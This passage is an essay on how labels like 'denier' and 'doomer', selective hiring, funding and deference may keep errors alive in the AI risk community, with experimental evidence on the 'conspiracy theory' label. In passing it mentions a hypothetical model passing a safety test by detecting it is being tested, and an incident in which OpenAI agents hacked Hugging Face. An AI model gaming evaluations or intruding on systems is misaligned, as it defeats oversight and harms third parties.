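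### Discounting in advance

Enough people are left to read Ruth's post, but many of them have already heard why deniers attack timelines. Like readers of Yampolskiy's 2021 survey, they have heard that doubters can't face bad news, have money in AI, or don't know the literature.

The philosopher Endre Begby (2021) calls a related tactic evidential preemption. A speaker makes a claim and also warns listeners that they will meet apparent evidence against it, implying that this evidence is misleading or that the speaker has already taken it into account. Listeners who trust the speaker then see little reason to change their minds when the evidence turns up.

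This can work even on careful people. Suppose a colleague of Ruth's is 80% confident in the model's date, and thinks an objection as detailed as Ruth's would have a 20% chance of appearing if the date were right and an 80% chance if it were wrong. After reading her post, the colleague should drop to 50%. But if the colleague has come to believe that deniers would produce such an objection whether or not the date was right, the post is equally likely in both cases and carries no information about the date, so the colleague stays at 80%. The colleague reasons correctly from that belief about deniers, but was mistaken to accept it.

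When a whole community reasons like this, it may be what C. Thi Nguyen, also a philosopher, calls an echo chamber. *Echo Chambers and Epistemic Bubbles* (Nguyen, 2020) defines an echo chamber as a community whose members trust each other far more than they trust anyone else, and who must share certain core beliefs to belong, including some that justify the distrust. The paper distinguishes this from an epistemic bubble, in which people merely haven't come across other views. Showing people what they missed can burst a bubble, but hearing from outsiders does little good in an echo chamber because its members have learned to distrust them.

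Criticism can even strengthen an echo chamber. If a leader predicts that outsiders will attack the group's beliefs, and they do, the leader seems more trustworthy. Nguyen's example is Pizzagate, an online conspiracy theory about a child trafficking ring in a pizza restaurant. A member of the forum that spread it went into the restaurant with a rifle, found no captive children, and surrendered. Other members decided that he was a paid actor.

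Until then he had been one of them, and Ruth could lose her standing in a similar way. Her colleagues used to give her the benefit of the doubt, but they may stop once they think of her as a denier, even when she makes a claim they could check in a minute, such as a release date.

The AI risk community only partly fits Nguyen's definition of an echo chamber. Its members share a core belief, that catastrophe is a serious possibility, but nobody has to distrust outsiders to join. One participant in the 2023 forum exchange also objected to the word "deniers", which a member of an echo chamber would be unlikely to do.

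There is also a dispute about whether preemption ever gives people a good reason to ignore evidence. Butzer (2024), in *Against Evidential Preemption*, argues that it does not. If a stranger says that it is 2 PM and adds that other people may say 4 PM, the sensible response is to trust the stranger less. The news that others disagree is itself evidence, and listeners should count it as soon as they hear it. A warning can seem to justify ignoring later critics, as when a professor of constitutional law warns against what people in a bar will say about a Supreme Court decision. In Butzer's view, the warning adds no justification in such cases, because listeners already had good reason to trust the professor more than the people in the bar.

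If Butzer is right, members who hear that "deniers" dispute a timeline should immediately ask how many do and how much they know. But Butzer is describing how people ought to reason, and accepts that preemption often persuades them anyway. Butzer also sets aside preemption that works by discrediting the critics themselves, which is the kind that calling them "deniers" most resembles.

### Lumping

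Even if a few colleagues look up the release dates and agree with Ruth, the community may keep using the old figure because people call so many different doubts denial. One person might doubt the dates, as Ruth does. Another might doubt the mechanism, thinking that an AI system could not take over without human help. A third might accept both but doubt the remedy, believing that a moratorium would only give the lead to less careful developers. These views are independent, and Rosenberg used "AI denialism" for claims about as unrelated.

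Members who haven't checked the dates themselves have to judge Ruth's objection by its type. Suppose that, of 100 objections people call denial, 90 dismiss the danger altogether, and three of those contain a valid point. The other ten identify a specific error, and six of those contain a valid point. A member who knows only that Ruth's objection is called "denial" would give it a 9% chance of being valid, while one who knows that it concerns a specific error would give it 60%. That difference could determine whether anyone opens the spreadsheet.

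The people who maintain the model may know that Ruth is right and still worry that a correction would help those who think the danger is imaginary. The worry is reasonable, since a headline announcing that an AI doom model was wrong would probably leave out that the error was 14 months. But if they don't correct the figure, the funder will keep rejecting three-year projects. They could reduce the risk of misuse by giving the size of the error in the first sentence of the correction.

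Lumping is the least studied of the four mechanisms and the easiest to avoid. Ruth's colleagues could say that she "thinks the doubling time is six months" instead of calling her a "denier". That takes a few more words, but people would then know which claim to check.

### The same argument for "doomer"

All of this applies in reverse to people who think AI risk is overblown. Tom, a hypothetical engineer at an AI company, considers talk of extinction silly. He finds that a model can pass his team's main safety test by detecting that it is being tested, so the company's products are riskier than his colleagues believe. He may keep this to himself so that they don't call him a doomer, and the people who would have backed him may already have resigned.

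If Tom does speak up, some colleagues will have heard Kayser-Bril's theory that warnings about extinction serve AI companies' interests. People who accept this theory will expect AI companies to keep issuing warnings whether or not the danger is real, so they will see each new one as confirmation. Tom's report could look to them like another self-serving warning, although he would rather not have found the problem. And because "doomer" is as broad a word as "denier", people can mistake a remark about one faulty test for a prediction of catastrophe.

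The effects of the labels "denier" and "doomer" don't cancel out, because someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 10% may be a denier to one group and a doomer to the other. If such people withdraw from both, the groups' average estimates will move further apart, and each group will have fewer members who can explain what the other thinks.

### Every field ignores some claims

The best reply to this argument is that every community has to ignore some people to function. Nguyen agrees that distrust is unavoidable, since nobody can check more than a small part of what they believe, and admits to disregarding people on all social and moral topics if they favor sexual orientation conversion therapy. Yudkowsky recommends expelling a dissenter only well after expulsion seems justified, but also thinks that online discussions have to exclude trolls and spam. In the same essay, he sees some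 truth in the view of Thomas Kuhn, a historian of science, that a science makes real progress only when its members stop trying to be understood by outsiders.

The reply shows that a community has to reject some claims, but not that it should distrust people before examining what they say. Joshi discusses a study that links a vaccine to autism. An expert can reasonably tell the public to disregard it, because the expert knows that the sample was small and that careful reviews of many studies found no link. Joshi even thinks social pressure against spreading the study could do good, provided the experts themselves were free to disagree. The expert here has examined the claim and has reasons other people can check.

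Ruth's colleagues could treat her objection the same way. If they reply that her release dates don't match the companies' announcements, she can check the announcements herself, but if they reply that deniers always say this sort of thing, she has nothing to check. Joshi similarly distinguishes penalties for poor evidence from penalties for an unwelcome conclusion. A researcher might lose opportunities because of sloppy statistics in the first case, or because a rigorous study had an unpopular result in the second.

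People can earn distrust. If someone has invented data three times, it makes sense to ignore their fourth claim without reading it. But that distrust rests on earlier claims that somebody examined, which is different from distrusting a person because of the conclusion they reached. Ballantyne (2015), in *Debunking Biased Thinkers*, observes that people often dismiss what others report by attributing bias to them, and often do so when they disagree.

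Even unbiased experts can go wrong by keeping an objection from other people. They may be right that Ruth's evidence changes nothing when added to what they know, but another reader might have unpublished test results that would overturn the model when combined with her dates. Joshi (2024), in *The Censor's Burden*, concludes that a censor must know that a claim is true and also have good reason to think that no future evidence could seriously challenge it. Calling someone a denier is much milder than censorship. But a person who uses the word to dismiss whatever Ruth says next year is also assuming that evidence they haven't seen won't matter, and a timeline model needs new data every time a company releases a new AI system.

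People will often disagree about whether they rejected an objection because it was weak or because of its conclusion. Joshi offers only a rough guide, which is to be more suspicious where a community is emotionally invested in the answer. Few people are emotionally invested in which of two materials conducts electricity better. Many members of the AI risk community, however, have chosen their careers, and often their friends, because of what they believe about AI, so they have more reason than most to check why they reject objections.

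## The case that hiring, funding and deference matter more than labels

Suppose nobody in Ruth's community has called anyone a denier. Her correction to the timeline model could still have no effect. The funder may have hired only people who already expected fast progress, so an early date looks normal to everyone there. Ruth may depend on that funder for next year's salary. And most of the people who cite the date may have taken it from one respected forecaster, and won't change it until the forecaster does. If this is how errors survive, labels mostly result from agreement that has other causes, and dropping the word "denier" would correct very few errors.

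### Who gets in

Much of the evidence comes from effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. The movement overlaps with the AI risk community and has funded much of that community's work. Its organizations like to recruit people who are "value-aligned". A critic who drew on experience of the movement from 2015 to 2020 wrote on the EA Forum, its main discussion site, that they could find no concise public definition of the term. The critic thought it meant accepting most of the movement's usual values, methods and priorities, and even its diet.

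A team that agrees on the basics doesn't have to argue about them every week, so preferring people who agree makes sense for any single job. The critic worried about the combined effect of many such decisions. Leaders of the central organizations choose the new staff and the grant recipients, and people move between these organizations, so newcomers tend to resemble the people who chose them. Members also prize intelligence, so someone puzzled by a leader's decision may keep quiet for fear of seeming slow. Small disagreements remain welcome, which reassures everyone that criticism is working. But an outsider's objection to a basic assumption is properly investigated only if someone influential inside finds it plausible, and this way of choosing people leaves fewer and fewer insiders who would.

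This would shift a group's average estimate much as Yudkowsky's evaporative cooling does, but with less open conflict, because many of the doubters never join.

The critic had figures on effective altruists' ethical views but none on their views about AI. In surveys between 2014 and 2019, 64% to 81% of effective altruists favored consequentialism, which judges actions by their results, compared with 23% of philosophers. Selective hiring is only one possible reason. People who care about results are more likely to join a movement devoted to them, and the critic allowed that effective altruists might be right. One commenter replied that members who advocate for future generations are more like an interest group than a government, so it matters less if they think alike. That may be true of campaigning, but a funder deciding whether a three-year project will finish in time needs an accurate estimate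 of the deadline.

### Who gets asked

Selection can also affect a published risk estimate directly. In February 2026 the organizers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in the field, surveyed its attendees. The 59 who agreed to share their answers gave a median probability of 25% for human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. The median respondent gave a 50% chance that by 2033 AI would be able to do more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy.

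One commenter objected to the organizers presenting these results as the views of "leaders and key thinkers". The commenter said the organizers had invited people partly for their shared ideas, given them memos by some of the most prominent people who held those ideas, polled them, and reported that the leaders agreed. The commenter guessed that the guests represented about 30% of the thinking on AI safety and existential risk.

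An organizer conceded that the guests were selected in this way, as one would expect at a meeting about existential risk, but thought many had answered before they read the memos. The organizer also pointed to the variety of views, and the estimates did range widely, from 5% to 95%. But none of the 59 put the risk at 1%, so people with that view were left out of the median without anyone having to call them deniers.

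According to the write-up, the sample probably leaned toward people who were already worried. The danger is that others will repeat the 25% without that caveat. Another commenter suggested that a better test of a gathering's diversity is whether the organizers invited the sharpest critics of the consensus from each school of thought, and guessed that the summit would get a middling score.

### Who pays

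In 2023 about ten effective altruists, most of whom worked on existential risk, published a long anonymous critique on the EA Forum. They called the movement homogeneous, hierarchical and too ready to ignore outside experts. They also said many members agreed in private but kept quiet to protect their careers and funding.

They argued that researchers have few alternative funders, because work on existential risk is hard to fund from outside the movement and one foundation, Open Philanthropy, dominated many areas of it. The main funders and researchers also know each other, so a critic who annoys one may expect to annoy the rest. Prominent funders had told applicants to feel free to disagree, and the writers believed the funders were sincere. But someone who needs the income and has noticed that critics seldom get grants may still drop a project that looks like an attack on the movement's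 assumptions.

The writers distinguish between shallow and deep criticism. They say members welcome a proposal to rate a project 12% higher but resist criticism of a basic assumption or a prominent person. If they are right, Ruth could probably correct a few release dates without trouble. A colleague who argued that it makes no sense to predict AI progress from the length of programming tasks would take a bigger risk.

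The best example for this view comes from effective altruism rather than AI. An entry in a contest for criticism of the movement warned against relying on cryptocurrency billionaires such as Sam Bankman-Fried, whose company FTX collapsed in November 2022. The entrant used a pseudonym for fear of damaging their career, and won nothing. Someone else posted a comment with reasons to be wary of Bankman-Fried, received heavy downvotes, and eventually deleted it. But the movement was running a contest for its own critics, which few movements do.

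All of this is testimony, and the writers admit that they cannot document some of their claims. They tell individual stories, such as that of the two researchers who lost collaborators over a critical paper called "Democratising Risk", but they don't count how many critics applied for grants or how many succeeded. Members who had criticized the movement without trouble had little reason to help write the post. Still, people censor themselves because of what they expect to happen, so the fear could suppress criticism even if every funder kept its promise.

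Money may also affect which arguments exist. In a forum discussion of selection effects, one participant observed that no community had put as much effort into finding arguments against AI risk as the AI risk community had into finding arguments for it. Another replied that people have had enough time to find the important arguments on both sides, so a reader can judge those directly. That is a fair answer for general arguments about superintelligence, but a weaker one for a claim about a model released last month, because testing it takes time and money.

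### Ten estimates that count as one

Members of the AI risk community often ask each other when they expect human-level AI, but few seem to have worked out an answer for themselves. Clarke (2022), in *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to*, suspected that people were treating each other's forecasts as independent when they all came from the same ten or so people.

Suppose eleven people at a dinner give their dates. Ten say 2032, but nine of them took that date from the tenth. The eleventh says 2045 and looks eccentric, because the average of all eleven dates is about 2033. Only two of the people did any forecasting, and their dates average between 2038 and 2039.

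Copying also makes an average less reliable than it looks. If ten people make independent errors of about ten years each, their average will typically be off by about three years, because the errors partly cancel. If they all copy the same person, it will typically be off by about ten. Even partial copying removes most of the benefit of averaging. When the errors are equally large and any two have a correlation of *r*, averaging *n* estimates is only as accurate as averaging *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, ten estimates are equivalent to 1.8 independent ones, and a thousand are equivalent to just under two.

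People who defer also have trouble correcting mistakes. *Dangers of deference*, another forum post, points out that someone who borrows an opinion doesn't get the details that produced it, and so can't tell how new evidence should change it. When Ruth announces that several release dates are wrong, a colleague who knows only the figure "28 months" can't judge whether that matters.

*Deference on AI timelines* (Clarke, 2023) reports a survey meant to find out how common this is, in which 91 forum users named the people whose views on timelines they deferred to most. The two most common answers were "myself" and Ajeya Cotra, each given at least twice as often as any of the rest. Daniel Kokotajlo, Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky and Holden Karnofsky came next. Clarke grouped Cotra, Christiano and Karnofsky because their views depend on similar assumptions or arguments.

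The number of respondents who named themselves counts against the idea that hardly anyone thinks independently. But the respondents were volunteers, and one commenter suspected that people with their own forecasts were more eager to take part because having one is a source of pride. Respondents also had to decide for themselves how much they needed to check a borrowed view before calling it their own.

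Deference can spread good judgments too. One forum user recalled asking more than a dozen people in 2018 why they expected AI to pass a certain threshold soon. They said that smart people they trusted expected it, and the prediction went back to Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind. AI passed the threshold about a year later. A community that defers heavily will be about as accurate as the few people it copies, so it matters how good their track records are. Ben Garfinkel has raised this question about Yudkowsky's forecasts.

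People seem to be poor at noticing when agreement comes from a single source. *The Illusion of Consensus* (Yousif, Aboody and Keil, 2019) describes four experiments in which participants were as confident in a conclusion when all the reports of it went back to one source as when the sources were independent. In follow-up research described in RealKM's *Research explores how we choose what to believe*, people gave more weight to independent sources once they understood that the sources had gathered their evidence separately, although they still gave some weight to the false consensus.

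That supports Clarke's remedy of saying "I just defer to Ajeya" instead of only giving a date. One forecaster in the forum discussion *broad timelines* goes further and usually gives probabilities close to what they would believe without deferring, so that others don't count the same opinion twice. Neither habit involves being polite to skeptics.

### Losing a job

An employer can put more pressure on a critic than a forum can. In the fall of 2026 OpenAI fired three of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of the incident in which its agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, a nonprofit that OpenAI had asked to investigate independently.

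The three published a letter on October 8. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), an Associated Press story, they feared that OpenAI's statements about the dismissals had weakened a culture in which staff could disagree openly about safety. OpenAI replied that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that the three had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information.

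Their accounts of why they were fired differ. In *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026), Korbak says he was told the problem was how he communicated with METR, which he says was his job. Wang says the company accused her of accessing an executive's email. She says it had given her that access for recruiting and failed to remove it when she asked. Balesni believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. The company told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but gave no specifics.

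Outsiders therefore can't tell who is right. But the dismissals could silence people even if OpenAI's account is accurate. Colleagues who don't know which rule the three broke may decide it is safest to say less to outside investigators. Before this case, Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024) had reported a similar worry. More than a dozen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind had asked AI companies to support "a culture of open criticism" and not to retaliate against people who disclose risks after other channels have failed.

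In the press accounts, neither side attributes the dismissals to anyone being a "doomer" or a "denier". The risk of dismissal also probably pushes researchers in the opposite direction from grants. An AI company has more to lose from an employee who says its systems are dangerous, while a funder devoted to AI risk has less reason to support someone who says the danger is small. The same researcher might hold back doubts about safety at a company and doubts about the danger at a nonprofit.

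### Labels as a tool for choosing people

People who think labels matter can reply that recruiters, funders and forum readers need a quick way to decide whom to choose and whom to believe, and that labels provide one. The anonymous critics of 2023 said that people who questioned the movement's basic assumptions were called "non-value-aligned" and said to have "poor epistemics", meaning bad habits of reasoning. They also reported seeing grantmakers dismiss scientific work because the people doing it were insufficiently value-aligned, and "non-value-aligned" is a heresy label when it is used that way.

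Deference also requires deciding whom not to believe. *Ingroup Deference*, a forum post, argues that where there is no consensus, effective altruists have no more reason to defer to each other than to anyone else. A commenter on Clarke's 2022 post described "anti-deference" toward skeptics such as Steven Pinker and Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who doubts that current methods will lead to human-level AI. The commenter suggested that if nobody in AI safety takes Marcus seriously, hearing his doubts might even make people expect human-level AI sooner. A word like "denier" would make it easier to treat a critic that way.

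This reply works better for labels in general than for "denier". The insiders' phrase was "non-value-aligned", and a grantmaker who gave up both terms could still reject the same application as "not a good fit". Unlike a private rejection, though, a public label can warn people who have never met the critic.

### Telling the explanations apart

Selection and deference affect what members of a community believe, while fear affects what they are willing to say. Researchers could separate these effects by asking members of one community to estimate the risk from AI, with a random half answering anonymously and the rest under their own names. If the median is 25% in the named group and 10% in the anonymous one, members are hiding doubts. If it is 25% in both, they probably mean what they say, and their estimates are more likely explained by who joined and whom they copied. Researchers could also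 invite objections to a popular forecast and compare what people submit with and without their names.

A gap between anonymous and named critics would not show whether people feared being insulted or losing a grant, since anonymity protects against both. To find out, the researchers would need to compare members who live on the community's grants with members who don't, such as tenured professors. If only the grant-funded members hide their doubts, money is the likelier reason. If the professors hide theirs too, they are probably worried about their reputations, which makes labels a more plausible cause.

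Even a result of 25% in both groups would not fully rule out harm from the label. If people with low estimates left years ago because they were tired of being called deniers, those who remain could be sincere. A survey of current members would miss this, so someone would also have to ask people why they left or turned down jobs.

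## What experiments show about dismissive labels

If Ruth's colleagues call her a denier, other members may become less likely to believe her, or they may believe her as much as before but be less willing to say so. The second problem is easier to fix, because an anonymous poll can reveal agreement that members are hiding.

No one appears to have run an experiment on the label "AI risk denier". The closest research is on "conspiracy theory", another dismissive phrase that sounds like a description. Politicians use it to dismiss accusations, and several scholars have argued that it discredits a claim regardless of the evidence.

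### Whether the label lowers belief

The psychologist Michael Wood noticed that nobody had tested this. *Some Dare Call It Conspiracy* (2016) reports his two online experiments. In the first, he asked 150 Americans to rate how likely 20 claims were, on a scale from 1 to 5. Fifteen were general suspicions, such as that the government is involved in terrorist attacks on its own soil. The other five referred to real events, including secret mind-control experiments on American citizens. Wood called the claims "conspiracy theories" for some participants and "ideas" for the others.

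The general suspicions averaged 2.46 whether they were called conspiracy theories or ideas. The historical claims averaged 3.34 when called conspiracy theories and 3.23 when called ideas. If the label had any effect on the historical claims, it helped them slightly, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

Many participants had probably already made up their minds about these subjects, so Wood invented a scandal for the second experiment. A group of 802 Americans read a short news article in which Canada's ruling Conservatives denied having used public money for their reelection campaign. About half saw a headline saying that "conspiracy theories" had emerged after the election, and the rest saw "corruption allegations" instead. Participants then rated from 1 to 7 how likely, plausible and convincing the accusations were, among other things.

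The average was 4.81 with the label and 4.89 without it, a difference of 0.07 standard deviations. The margin of error allows a drop of up to 0.23 points, so the label may have a small effect, but it can't have turned many believers into doubters. The label made no more difference to people who generally reject conspiracy theories than to people who accept them.

This supports those who think vocabulary matters little, but Wood's headline labeled an accusation, whereas "denier" labels a person. Wood suggests that the public may think worse of conspiracy theorists than of their theories, since films often have heroes who expose a conspiracy but tend to portray conspiracy theorists as paranoid. The article did mention people who took the accusations seriously, and any harm to their reputation didn't make the accusations less believable. But participants never had to judge a second claim from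 the same people, and a heresy label can do much of its damage by making people's later claims less believable.

In *Is the label "conspiracy theory" a cause or a consequence of disbelief*, Douglas, van Prooijen and Sutton (2021) repeated the first experiment with 170 Americans and more questions. Participants read ten claims and answered seven questions about each, including whether other people would dismiss it or ridicule anyone who believed it. Only one of the 14 comparisons between "conspiracy theories" and "ideas" was statistically significant. Fourteen independent tests have about an even chance of producing at least one false positive, so a single significant result is unremarkable. However, a sample this small could easily have missed a modest effect.

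At the end, the researchers asked participants what the study had called the claims. Of those who had read about "ideas", 42 answered "conspiracy theories", while only one person who had read "conspiracy theories" answered "ideas". Many people had evidently supplied the label themselves. When the researchers excluded everyone who answered wrongly, even the one significant difference disappeared, so people who imagined the label can't alone explain the missing effect. Still, some readers of Ruth's post may think "denier" without any prompting, and a forum rule against the word wouldn't prevent that.

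### "Just another conspiracy theory"

A later survey of 1,000 American adults seemed to find the effect that Wood had not. Its designers objected that other researchers were citing Wood's two experiments as conclusive. They randomly assigned each participant one of three statements about President Kennedy's assassination and asked how confident the participant was that it was true, from 0 to 10. The first was that people other than Lee Harvey Oswald had been involved. The second added that this "conspiracy theory" was justified. In the third, the claim was described as an "unjustified belief" and "just another conspiracy theory". Agreeing with the third statement meant rejecting the claim, so the researchers reversed its scores.

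Belief that others were involved averaged 6.25 with the first wording, 6.22 with the second and 4.78 with the third. The gap between the first and third averages is about half a standard deviation, or seven times the difference in Wood's second experiment. The share of people who strongly believed others were involved was 48% with the first wording and 30% with the third. The researchers concluded that mentioning the label has no effect, but that using it to dismiss a claim makes people much less likely to endorse the claim. If they are right, we can infer little about "denier" from Wood's null result, because people rarely use that word neutrally.

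But the third statement did more than add a dismissive label. Someone sure that several people plotted to kill Kennedy might agree that this is a conspiracy theory, since it is a theory about a conspiracy, and the survey would have counted that person as believing that Oswald acted alone.

The reversed scoring causes another problem, because people tend to agree with survey statements regardless of content. Suppose the label has no effect, the true average is 5.5, and everyone shifts their answer 0.75 points toward agreement. The first version would then average 6.25 and the third, after reversal, 4.75, which is almost exactly what the survey found. A fairer comparison would have used another statement that rejected the claim as unjustified, but without the words "conspiracy theory".

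### Disbelief first

People may also use the label because they already disbelieve a claim. Douglas and her co-workers tested this in three more studies. In one, with 199 participants, the less people believed a statement, the more they favored calling it a conspiracy theory. That is only a correlation, so in the other two, with 150 and 151 participants, the researchers made some statements more believable than others. Participants preferred the label for the less believable ones.

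In *Call it a conspiracy*, Prims (2024) addressed the same question by studying believers. In the first of two studies, 254 people read summaries of 20 news articles, half from mainstream sites and half from conspiracy sites. They rated how true each one was, then said whether it contained a conspiracy theory. The more they believed an article from a conspiracy site, the less likely they were to recognize that it contained a conspiracy theory. Each additional standard deviation of belief roughly halved the odds of a correct answer (odds ratio 0.47). At that rate, someone with an 80% chance of recognizing a conspiracy theory would have a 65% chance if they believed it one standard deviation more.

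The difficulty appeared mostly in quick answers, which suggests that believers had never thought of applying the label, not that they were searching for reasons to reject it. This part of the result is less certain, however, because it weakens when the analysis leaves out unusually slow responses.

In the second study, with 251 people, Prims gave half the participants a definition of a conspiracy theory as a claim that powerful people are working together in secret to achieve something at others' expense. People who had the definition and had to think about whether it applied could recognize when a claim they believed was a conspiracy theory, but they went on believing it.

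If "denier" works in a similar way, a colleague who uses it about Ruth has usually rejected her argument already, and would still reject it if they used a different word. The label would then reflect disagreement rather than cause it. It could still influence members who defer to that colleague, but none of these experiments tests this, since the participants had no reason to trust whoever had chosen the label.

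A definition would also help less with "denier" than with "conspiracy theory". People can check whether a claim involves a secret plan by powerful people without deciding whether the claim is true. But Yampolskiy's 2021 definition of AI risk denial includes "unwarranted doubt", so people must decide whether the doubt is warranted before they can apply the definition, and those who disagree about the danger would still disagree about who is in denial.

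These findings also don't rule out deliberate attempts to persuade, since people may use a label to try to persuade others even if it doesn't work. In PsyPost's *Psychology study explores how labeling an idea a conspiracy theory impacts its credibility*, Douglas said that people might use such terms to make others more skeptical, but that researchers still know little about why people use them.

### The cost of saying it

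The Kennedy survey paper contains an objection to Wood's conclusion that is stronger than the survey's own results. Wood measured belief, but scholars who worried about the phrase often feared that it silenced people. A label can lower someone's standing or end a conversation even if nobody changes their mind about the claim.

Lantian, Muller and colleagues (2018) studied what people expect to happen when they defend a stigmatized view. They asked French internet users to write a text supporting or criticizing conspiracy theories about the 2015 shooting at the Paris offices of *Charlie Hebdo*, a satirical magazine. Those who wrote in support were more afraid of social exclusion, apparently because they expected other people to think badly of them. People who were asked to imagine defending or criticizing conspiracy theories in front of an audience showed a similar pattern.

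This is evidence that people expect to be treated badly for defending certain views. It is weaker evidence about the effect of a label, because the materials used the phrase "conspiracy theories" for both supporters and critics. In the experiment by Douglas and colleagues, calling a claim a conspiracy theory also didn't make participants any more likely to expect ridicule for believing it. The stigma may attach mainly to the view, whatever people call it. Ruth's colleagues could be just as afraid to defend a later date in a community where nobody says "denier", if they have seen others treated badly for defending one.

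Fear also doesn't always lead to silence. The French participants wrote what the researchers told them to write, so the experiments can't show how many would have kept quiet if they had been free to choose. Surveys that ask academics whether they hold back their opinions measure self-censorship more directly, although they rely on self-reports.

### Punishing a dissenter one agrees with

Some people who give in to social pressure may go on to apply it to others. In *The False Enforcement of Unpopular Norms*, Willer, Kuwabara and Macy (2009) use the term "false enforcement" for publicly enforcing a norm one doesn't privately support. They argue that people who go along with a group worry about looking insincere, and that criticizing a dissenter is one way to seem sincere.

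In the first experiment, 52 students tasted three cups of nonalcoholic wine. All three came from the same bottle, but the experimenters had added vinegar to cup C. Before rating the wines, the students saw ratings that supposedly came from four other tasters but were actually generated by a computer. All four liked A and rated B much lower, on average even lower than C. After each student had answered, another simulated taster disagreed with the group by giving A and B the same rating.

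Of the 51 students with usable data, 27 rated B below A. Some of them may have preferred A anyway rather than given in to the group, since tastes vary and 11 students rated B above A despite what the group had said.

The students then graded one another's skill as tasters. The researchers told a randomly chosen half that everyone would see their grades, and the other half that nobody would. Students who had sided with the group graded the dissenter lower than the other tasters when grades were public, but higher when grades were private. Students who hadn't sided with the group favored the dissenter either way. The combined effect of conformity and publicity was statistically significant (p < 0.03), but the sample was small.

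A second experiment, with 76 students, replaced the wine with a passage of academic nonsense that the physicist Alan Sokal had written as part of a hoax. The experimenters attributed it to an invented Harvard philosopher. Students who graded it privately gave it an average of 1.56 on a scale where an A is worth 4. Those who graded it publicly, after seeing four simulated readers praise it, gave it an average of 2.73, or about a B−. Students who had praised the passage then graded a lone critic lower than the admirers when their grades were public, but about the same when their grades were private.

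These students may not have been trying to deceive anyone, but their behavior could still mislead others. To test this, the researchers told another 45 students about a person who had publicly praised the same passage. In one version, this person rated a fellow admirer 8 out of 10 for competence and a critic 3. In the other, both got 5. The students then guessed what the person privately thought of the passage. Their guesses averaged 7.73 out of 10 in the first version and 6.31 in the second, a difference of about one standard deviation. Students who thought poorly of the passage themselves were no more suspicious than the rest. Because the first version included a high rating for the admirer as well as a low one for the critic, the result doesn't show how much effect the low rating had alone.

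Suppose a colleague of Ruth's also doubts the 28-month date but has cited it in a grant application. That colleague might call her a denier to avoid suspicion, and others would probably take the insult as a sign of conviction. This would be an exception to the pattern Douglas and her co-workers found, in which people used a label because they disbelieved the claim. Their participants chose labels in an online survey, where they had no colleagues to impress.

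### Vinegar and release dates

False enforcement has limits. In a pilot of the wine experiment, Willer and his co-workers had simulated tasters praise the cup with vinegar in it. The 18 students still rated the untainted cup B higher, at 3.83 against 2.78. The researchers suspect that people conform only if they are somewhat unsure of the truth or the pressure is stronger than it was in the laboratory.

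A wrong release date is like the vinegar, because anyone who looks it up can tell that it is wrong. Ruth's colleagues would find it hard to keep defending it. The probability of human extinction is more like the choice between two identical cups, because members cannot directly check their own impression against the group's. Social pressure is therefore likely to distort the estimates that members are least able to correct by other means.

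### From strangers to colleagues

Almost all the participants in these experiments were students or people recruited online, and they had no stake in whether the claims were true. In AI risk communities, by contrast, the same person may read a member's posts, review their grant applications and later interview them for a job.

Wood noted that participants answered anonymously, and that people might be quicker to reject a "conspiracy theory" in front of their peers. Willer and colleagues likewise expected false enforcement, in which people publicly enforce a norm they don't privately support, to be stronger in groups whose members depend on each other for approval, such as professional groups. The students they studied were strangers who communicated through computers and had little reason to expect to meet again. Members of AI risk communities who depend on their peers' approval should therefore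 be more cautious about what they say than the participants in these experiments.

A dismissive label's effect on belief could be smaller or larger in AI risk communities than in the experiments. Members of these communities know much more about AI than Wood's participants knew about Canadian politics, and they have more reason to get the answer right, so a label should influence them less. But a newcomer who hears a respected researcher call someone a denier has more reason to take notice than someone who reads an unfamiliar headline. The experiments are therefore better evidence about experienced members than about new ones.

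Insulting a skeptic can also make the critic look insincere. Kim and Zuckerman Sivan (2017), in *Faking It Is Hard to Do*, point out that the people in Willer's experiments had to grade the dissenter. In ordinary life, someone who hears an unpopular opinion can usually say nothing. Kim and Zuckerman Sivan ran online experiments in which Americans read about a fictional group of students discussing alcohol on campus. Readers thought a student who criticized a rule-breaker was sincere if the situation required an opinion. They became suspicious if the student spoke up unprompted in a setting where people had reason to fear being accused of secretly breaking the rule. Potential critics who anticipate this suspicion may say nothing, so groups may enforce their norms less than one would expect.

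Nobody has to comment on Ruth's forum post, so someone who calls her a denier may make others question their motives, at least if members already suspect each other of hiding doubts. Members of a hiring panel or grant review, however, have to give an opinion of the candidate, so someone with private doubts could reject a skeptic without looking overeager. If false enforcement happens in AI risk communities, it may therefore be more common in hiring and grant decisions than in public arguments.

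Whether a false norm spreads may also depend on how much of the community each member can see. In *The Emperor's Dilemma* (2005), Centola, Willer and Macy simulated a population in which a few fanatics supported a norm and the vast majority opposed it. When everyone was connected to everyone else, the norm never took over. When people could see only their immediate neighbors, it could become established in one place and then spread. Adding links between distant parts of the network made this less likely. Surprisingly, adding more fanatics did too.

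These results suggest that a small community isn't necessarily more vulnerable than a large one, though they depend on the rules the researchers gave their simulated people, and real members can talk to each other in ways the model leaves out. Members can see how many others have doubts much more easily if they argue on a single public forum than if they mostly talk in separate offices and private chats. Ruth may find it easier to get support for her correction on the forum than in an office where all four of her colleagues cite the 28-month date.

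## What the word "denier" did in the climate debate

The experiments on the label "conspiracy theory" lasted a few minutes and mostly involved strangers. The climate debate is a better guide to what might happen to Ruth, because people have used "denier" in it for about 20 years, with careers and laws at stake. But its effects are harder to isolate, because nobody controlled who got the label or when. Scholars who write about the word's effects have mostly argued about them instead of measuring them. It is easier to check whether climate scientists kept correcting their own mistakes, since corrections have names and dates.

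### Two letters about a keyword

In 2010 William Anderegg, James Prall and Jacob Harold published a study that divided climate researchers into those convinced by the evidence for human-caused climate change and those unconvinced, and listed "climate denier" among its key terms. O'Neill and Boykoff (2010) objected in *Climate denier, skeptic, or contrarian?*, a letter to the same journal. They warned that "continued indiscriminate use of the terms will further polarize views on climate change" (quoted in the Breakthrough Institute's *Questioning the Wisdom of Denier Discourse*).

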